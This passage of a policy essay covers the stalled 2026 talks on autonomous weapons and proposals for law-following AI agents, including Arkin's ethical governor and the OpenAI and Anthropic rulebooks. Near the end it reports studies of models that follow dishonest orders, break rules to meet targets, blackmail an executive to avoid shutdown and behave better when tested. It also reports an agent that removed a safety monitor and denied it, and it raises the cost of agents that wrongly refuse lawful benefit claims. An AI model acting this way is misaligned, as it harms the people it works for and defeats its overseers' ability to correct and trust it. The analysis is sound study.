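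Under the consensus rule, no majority could override an objection. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, 16 November, and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates met informally to get around its veto, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises reporting by Politico and NPR. Russia again argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons. Its head of delegation reportedly also claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

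Other governments preferred to let Russia and the United States do the objecting. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, though of these only Israel had voted against the October resolution. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. This fits the findings of *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), which draws on confidential interviews with diplomats from every UN regional group. Governments weighed many considerations in private, but the public debate made it seem they could only be for or against a treaty.

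Delegates weakened the proposed mandate step by step. The table follows the account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

| When | Task proposed for 2027 and 2028 | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol | A clear majority supported this, and a dozen states wanted it within a year |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or only "consider and formulate", a protocol or one or more instruments | The main aim was now to clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary" |
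| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Hardly anyone seemed to know what this meant |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts | Delegates first presumed it would be a protocol, then dropped the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument, by consensus, with prohibitions and restrictions | The text left open whether any of it would be binding |
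| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Negotiation, prohibitions and restrictions had all gone |

A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries that wanted a treaty, including Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November.

The expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Any party can therefore block the text during drafting and later block its adoption as a protocol. Still, the group's members have agreed to try to write a whole instrument, while their previous mandate was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument".

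Switzerland's foreign ministry called this a significant step forward and evidence that progress was possible despite geopolitical tensions. The ministry had a stake in the result, since the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference. But it acknowledged that the need for consensus had prevented the binding mandate most states wanted and that the main work still lay ahead, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but said people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

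The ICRC (2026), which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Three days after the conference ended, the ICRC's president made the argument to the UN Security Council. The title of her statement, *ICRC president* (Spoljaric, 2026), declares that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control". Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put civilians at risk. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, objected that states had settled for a 14th year of talking about the weapons.

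The critics have the better case on binding rules, because the governments that objected in 2026 will have the same veto in 2028. But the result mostly shows what Russia and the United States would accept, and is not evidence that their commanders could not limit targets, area and time. The Pentagon's own directive already calls for some of these limits.

### Votes in New York and a summit in Spain

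Votes in the General Assembly are a better guide to what most governments want because no state has a veto there, although its disarmament resolutions are not binding. In November 2025, its First Committee approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to five, with five abstentions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported that the United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier but voted against this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The resolution mainly called on states to discuss the opportunities and risks, and provided for a three-day meeting. The US delegation nevertheless said it risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology.

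Another resolution that day called on nuclear-armed states to ensure that people, not machines, keep ultimate control over nuclear weapons. It passed by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against this one too, although Congress had adopted a similar policy for American nuclear weapons less than a year earlier. The United States may therefore have objected more to international oversight than to human control.

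Governments have also tried voluntary commitments outside the UN, at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the first declaration, in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed *Pathways to Action*, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel were not among them. The document was meant to put the earlier declarations into practice. It drew on an expert commission's advice that people should remain responsible for military AI from design to use, and that AI must never be able to authorise a nuclear strike.

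The summit suggests that governments may object to voluntary rules as well as binding ones. The United States declined to sign a voluntary text in Spain, then argued for voluntary norms in Geneva nine months later. It may have declined because of particular provisions, but Project Ploughshares also found no sign that the current US administration intends to support an earlier American-backed declaration on military AI, which more than 60 countries had endorsed.

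### A treaty without the largest armies

States that want binding rules could avoid a Russian or American veto by negotiating them outside the CCW. Governments frustrated with the CCW's rules on landmines negotiated the 1997 ban separately, and others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons came from a conference that the General Assembly set up by majority vote. The CCW has not produced a new protocol since 2003.

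A separate treaty could be stricter, since its supporters would not have to weaken it to satisfy its opponents. It could ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the others to military objects, a fixed area and a set time. Members could also agree not to supply parts for prohibited weapons or help an ally use them. That might affect a non-member that buys camera sensors from a member or flies drones from a member's bases.

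But the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out, at least at first. A treaty among the 98 states on the campaign's list would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel, and some of those 98 might hesitate to sign once the talks had moved away from the major powers. Countries that fear invasion would have particular reason to, as the withdrawals from the landmine treaty suggest. Negotiators could make joining easier with a clause that suspends some limits if an enemy ignores them, but civilians would then lose protection when they were most likely to need it.

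Supporters also have to decide whether to wait for the expert group to finish in 2028. Waiting would keep the major powers in the discussion, but armies may become harder to restrain once they have bought the weapons and trained with them. Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere, while Hiebert urges middle powers to write a code of conduct that the major powers could adopt later. Before the conference, Blanchard and Goussac recommended that anyone seeking an agreement on autonomous weapons build on the Geneva group's draft, whatever the forum.

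## Machines built to follow the law

A supervisor may have too little time to stop a machine's unlawful act, or may not notice it. Some lawyers and engineers therefore want machines that refuse such acts themselves. Hibbard interpreted Etzioni's rule this way. Etzioni had worried about the problem since 1994, when he and Daniel Weld predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that this prediction was wrong, since people adopted the agents anyway.

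### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the proposal. It covers future AI agents that could do anything a human expert can do at a computer. It proposes that in high-stakes settings, above all government, the law should require such agents to obey at least the core of constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law. An agent would be loyal to its principal, the person it works for, but would refuse illegal orders.

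They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which is also loyal but obeys the law only when that serves its principal. For example, a company's agent could steal a rival's price list worth €1 million. If the agent estimates a 2% chance that the company will have to pay €10 million for the theft, the expected cost is €200,000, so a henchman would steal the list. If the penalty were €60 million, the expected cost would be €1.2 million and the henchman would not steal it. A law-following agent would refuse in both cases.

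Heavy penalties can therefore control henchmen if the authorities catch enough of them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this but point out that legal immunity often protects governments and their officials from such penalties. They also fear that a government staffed by henchmen would be more prone to tyranny, because human employees sometimes refuse unlawful orders.

More controversially, they want the law to impose duties on the agents themselves. An agent would become a "legal actor", with duties but not necessarily rights, so it would not be a legal person. They argue that if a machine can read laws, reason about them and try to comply, the law should require it to. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which criticises other parts of the proposal, accepts that the law already recognises actors without full personhood. Spanish tax law, for instance, can treat an estate that no heir has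 yet accepted as a taxpayer.

Placing these duties on machines might also help victims. An employer is normally liable for an employee's tort only if the employee has committed one. If a machine has no duties, it arguably cannot commit a tort, so there is nothing to attribute to the company behind it. Command responsibility has the same problem when the only subordinate is an autonomous weapon. But legislators could more simply make the company liable as if a person had done what the machine did.

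In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) show that engineers can also act before the law changes. They survey "legal alignment", a field whose researchers train systems to comply with legal rules, adapt lawyers' methods for interpreting unclear texts, and borrow legal concepts to make AI more trustworthy. A developer can train a system to act as if the laws on fraud or copyright applied to it, whether or not they do. Kolt and colleagues regard legal compliance as a minimum, not a substitute for regulating the companies that build and use AI.

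### Rules written as code

The oldest way to make a machine follow a law is to translate the law into a program. In 2011, French government developers began OpenFisca, an open-source program that calculates taxes and benefits. Supporters of "rules as code" want officials to write the legal text and the program together, so they find ambiguities before the law takes effect.

Britain's main disability benefit for adults of working age shows how much of a legal rule a program can apply. A programmer who encodes a rule about walking 50 metres has to decide how to treat a claimant who can walk that far only on some days. Under the regulations, a difficulty generally counts if it affects her on more than half of days, which a program can easily check. But the regulations also require an assessment of whether she can walk that far safely. No program can work this out from a distance in metres, so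 someone has to assess her falls and enter "yes" or "no", and the program then applies that person's judgement.

Code can also apply the wrong rule perfectly, as Australia's Robodebt system did. If the government had published its formula, a welfare lawyer could have entered the earnings of someone who worked half the year and seen that it produced a false debt. Publishing the code helps outsiders compare it with the statute, but it does not force officials to correct errors.

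O'Keefe and colleagues think that hard-coding a few rules is outdated for advanced agents. AI systems can already read statutes, search for court decisions and reason about both in ordinary language. An agent could therefore follow a law that nobody had hard-coded, keep up with amendments and consult a lawyer in difficult cases.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known plan for a law-abiding weapon is older than these language models. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin described an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It stands between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out, and works roughly as follows:

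1. Sensors and databases supply facts about the target and its surroundings.
2. The governor compares these facts with prohibitions taken from the law of war. If the attack would violate any of them, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether the weapon's orders or rules of engagement oblige it to attack this target. If they do not, it withholds fire.
4. It estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and firing position, and looks for the least harmful option that would still destroy the target.
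5. If even that option would cause too much harm for a target of this importance, it blocks the attack. Otherwise it permits the attack.

Arkin's team tested a prototype of the governor in simulations. One was based on a 2006 incident in which American forces did not attack Taliban fighters gathered at a cemetery in Afghanistan. The governor also withheld fire, because its rules protected cemeteries.

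The third step partly addresses Shany and Shereshevsky's fear of weapons that attack every lawful target, since the governor requires a positive reason to fire. However, a commander could supply such a reason for every enemy fighter in the area.

The fifth step is more troublesome. Suppose officers decide that destroying a rocket launcher can justify up to two expected civilian deaths. If a bomb would probably kill four civilians and a small missile one, the governor selects the missile. But the officers set that limit before they knew which launcher the weapon would find, or whether that launcher would be about to fire on a city or out of ammunition. The governor also depends on its records, and one that relied on the outdated American records could have approved the strike on the school in Minab.

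### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers of language models usually write down principles for how they want a model to behave. As Kolt and colleagues describe it, people or other AI systems then evaluate the model's answers against these principles, and training makes the better answers more likely. Some models also reason about the principles before they answer. This training makes lawful behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it, and it adds no separate gate like Arkin's governor, which can block an action.

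The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public rulebook for its models, required the models to comply with applicable laws. OpenAI could override this requirement, but users and developers building on the models could not. In one example, someone in Brooklyn asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people, and the model should write one without the exclusion. If local law required the model to leave information out of an answer, the model had to tell the user what type of information was missing and why.

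OpenAI has since revised the rulebook and published the current version on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a rulebook built around five values. Its foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and obeying the law is not one of the five values. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new rulebook with an earlier version and found that the order of authority was essentially unchanged and that the description of the rules nobody can override put more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable laws. A new provision bars the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task.

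Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) relies more on the model's judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to act like a conscientious professional, which includes following relevant laws, and to weigh the rule of law alongside other values. The document absolutely prohibits a few extreme actions, such as helping with a bioweapons attack, but it does not make obeying the law an absolute duty. Businesses may not direct Claude to act illegally against their own customers, for instance by discriminating unlawfully. Claude should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, even if no law forbids it. If Claude discovers a crime, it can object and stop working, but for now Anthropic basically rules out reporting the crime to outsiders without authorisation.

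Both companies therefore want lawful behaviour, but neither has adopted all of O'Keefe's proposal, and each can rewrite its own document. Partly for this reason, a commentary in Lawfare objected to the word "constitution". It argued that a public constitution protects people by limiting their ruler's power, while Anthropic wrote its document to train and steer a product.

### Whether models obey under pressure

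Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" its rulebook. *SpecEval* (2025) found similar gaps when it compared 16 models from six companies with the companies' own written rules. Compliance differed by up to 20% between providers. The study did not test whether the models follow the law.

Nils Köbis and colleagues came closer to testing illegal orders in a study published in Nature in 2025. Participants wrote instructions for an agent, either a person or a language model, and could earn more by having it misreport die rolls or, in another task, understate income for tax. The models were far more likely than the people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicitly forbidding the specific kind of cheating reduced it but usually did not eliminate it.

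In December 2025, Miles Li and colleagues released a benchmark of 40 scenarios, each of which gave an agent a job with a performance target that it could meet by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. One version of each scenario instructed the agent to reach the target, and the other only gave it an incentive to do so. The 12 models tested broke the rules in 1.3% to 71.4% of cases, with nine of them between 30% and 50%. Models often recognised the same actions as unethical when the researchers asked about them separately, so teaching them more law would not necessarily have helped.

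In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email and found that models might commit a crime without being told to. In the main scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Telling models not to behave this way reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it.

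These percentages do not show how often agents break the law in ordinary work. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and companies have since released much more capable models. But one result is a problem for any test of lawfulness. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. *The Law-Following AI Framework* warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully only while somebody is evaluating it. Constantin also describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which an agent of the company's removed a safety monitor and afterwards denied it.

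In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the proposal, argue that governments must verify an agent's obedience before they give it public power. To be 95% confident that an agent breaks the law in fewer than one case in 10,000, an agency would need about 30,000 realistic trials with no violations. At a rate of one in 10,000, an agency that makes a million decisions a year would still act unlawfully about 100 times. If the agent can tell which cases are tests, even 30,000 trials with no violations prove little about how it will act in real cases.

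### Vague, conflicting and unjust laws

A language model has an advantage over Arkin's governor in applying a word such as "excessive", because it can consider the circumstances of an attack without needing a number fixed in advance. But lawyers disagree about the right answers, so its developers have no agreed set of examples to train it on. Whoever grades its answers during training helps decide how much civilian harm is too much. If an army uses the same model everywhere, that person's view replaces the differing judgements of hundreds of commanders.

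Methods of legal interpretation do not remove this choice. Kolt and colleagues list several that a developer could select, including following a law's wording and following its purpose. An agent that follows the wording might refuse a disability claimant who can walk 50 metres but often falls, while one that follows the purpose might pay her. A court would have to be able to say which decision is right, and the agency would then have to change how the agent decides.

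Some legal conflicts have no lawful solution. An American court might order a company to hand over customers' emails stored in Ireland, while the GDPR forbids the transfer. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an agent could determine which law applies from where it operates, where its servers or users are, whom its action affects, or what a contract stipulates. These tests can give different answers, and a company could write its contracts to select the most convenient law. If every option breaks some law, the agent should probably stop and refer the matter to people who can negotiate with the court or accept the penalty.

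Unjust laws are a harder problem, because an agent could do harm by obeying them. A government might require landlords to report tenants from a persecuted minority. An agent that refuses only illegal actions would send the reports, and under this law refusing would be illegal. OpenAI addressed such cases by ranking its rule on obeying the law below principles that forbid helping with persecution or mass surveillance. This protects the tenants, but it also lets a company decide which laws are too unjust to follow.

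O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to company values partly because democratic legislatures make the law. That argument is much weaker under a dictatorship, where perfect obedience would help the ruler. Even in a democracy, people have sometimes improved bad laws by breaking them. It seems best to treat the law as a minimum, as Kolt and colleagues do, and to publish a short list of things an agent will not do even if a law requires them.

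### When an official gives an unlawful order

If Australian officials had asked a law-following agent to run Robodebt in 2015, it could have read the statute, seen that income averaging was unlawful and refused to send the debt notices. The officials might have replied that the scheme was legal, as the Cabinet proposal implied. Accepting every such assurance would leave people unprotected from dishonest officials, while rejecting them all would let a machine's reading of a disputed statute override an elected government's.

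O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how much legal risk an agent may take. A fixed limit would work badly for a scheme like Robodebt. An agent that acts whenever it is at least 95% sure an action is lawful might send 20,000 notices a week. If their legality depended on separate facts about each person, about 1,000 might be unlawful. But all the Robodebt notices relied on the same averaging method, so a 5% doubt about that method would have meant a 5% chance that every notice was unlawful. The more people one legal question affects, the less doubt an agent should tolerate before asking for an independent legal opinion or a court ruling.

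Officials could also have run the scheme without the agent, since averaging needs only simple arithmetic. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to stop people from switching to a more obedient system that would break the law for them. People might have to prove that an agent follows the law before using it in high-stakes work, other rules could deny legal effect to what such systems do, and large computing facilities could refuse to run them. None of these measures would have stopped officials from doing the averaging in a spreadsheet, so a law-following agent cannot replace courts and auditors.

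### What would still be left to people

Of the four claims in legal subordination, law-following AI best supports the claim that the law applies whatever tool people use, because it could prevent violations before they harm anyone. Whether it also supports the claim that duties fall on people and institutions depends on how legislators write the new rules. O'Keefe and colleagues would give the machine duties too, which is compatible with that claim as long as nobody else's duties shrink. OpenAI tells customers in its *Usage policies* (2026) that these rules are "no substitute for legal requirements". Still, a company might argue in its defence that it had bought an agent certified as law-following and could do no more. Legislators could rule out this defence, much as California already stops companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

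A machine built to follow the law could lawfully decide a million benefit claims without a person considering any of the claimants, which would not satisfy those who defend human judgement for the sake of dignity. But where a law requires a person to decide, as Article 22 of the GDPR sometimes does, the machine must stop and wait for that person's decision. An autonomous weapon would also have to wait if the ICRC is right that people must make the legal determinations in an attack, though it may be too late to ask once the weapon is in the air.

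The machine also cannot answer for the result, since it has no money of its own and a court cannot meaningfully punish it. It could cause a new kind of harm by refusing to do something lawful. For example, it might misread an amendment on a Friday night, misclassify payments to 10,000 disabled people as illegal, and stop them. The agency would have to explain the error and compensate those people, and it would need someone with the power to overrule the machine before Monday. A dishonest official could use the same power to force through an unlawful scheme. The agency could guard against this by requiring a second official, from outside the department, to approve each override and by sending a record of it to an auditor.
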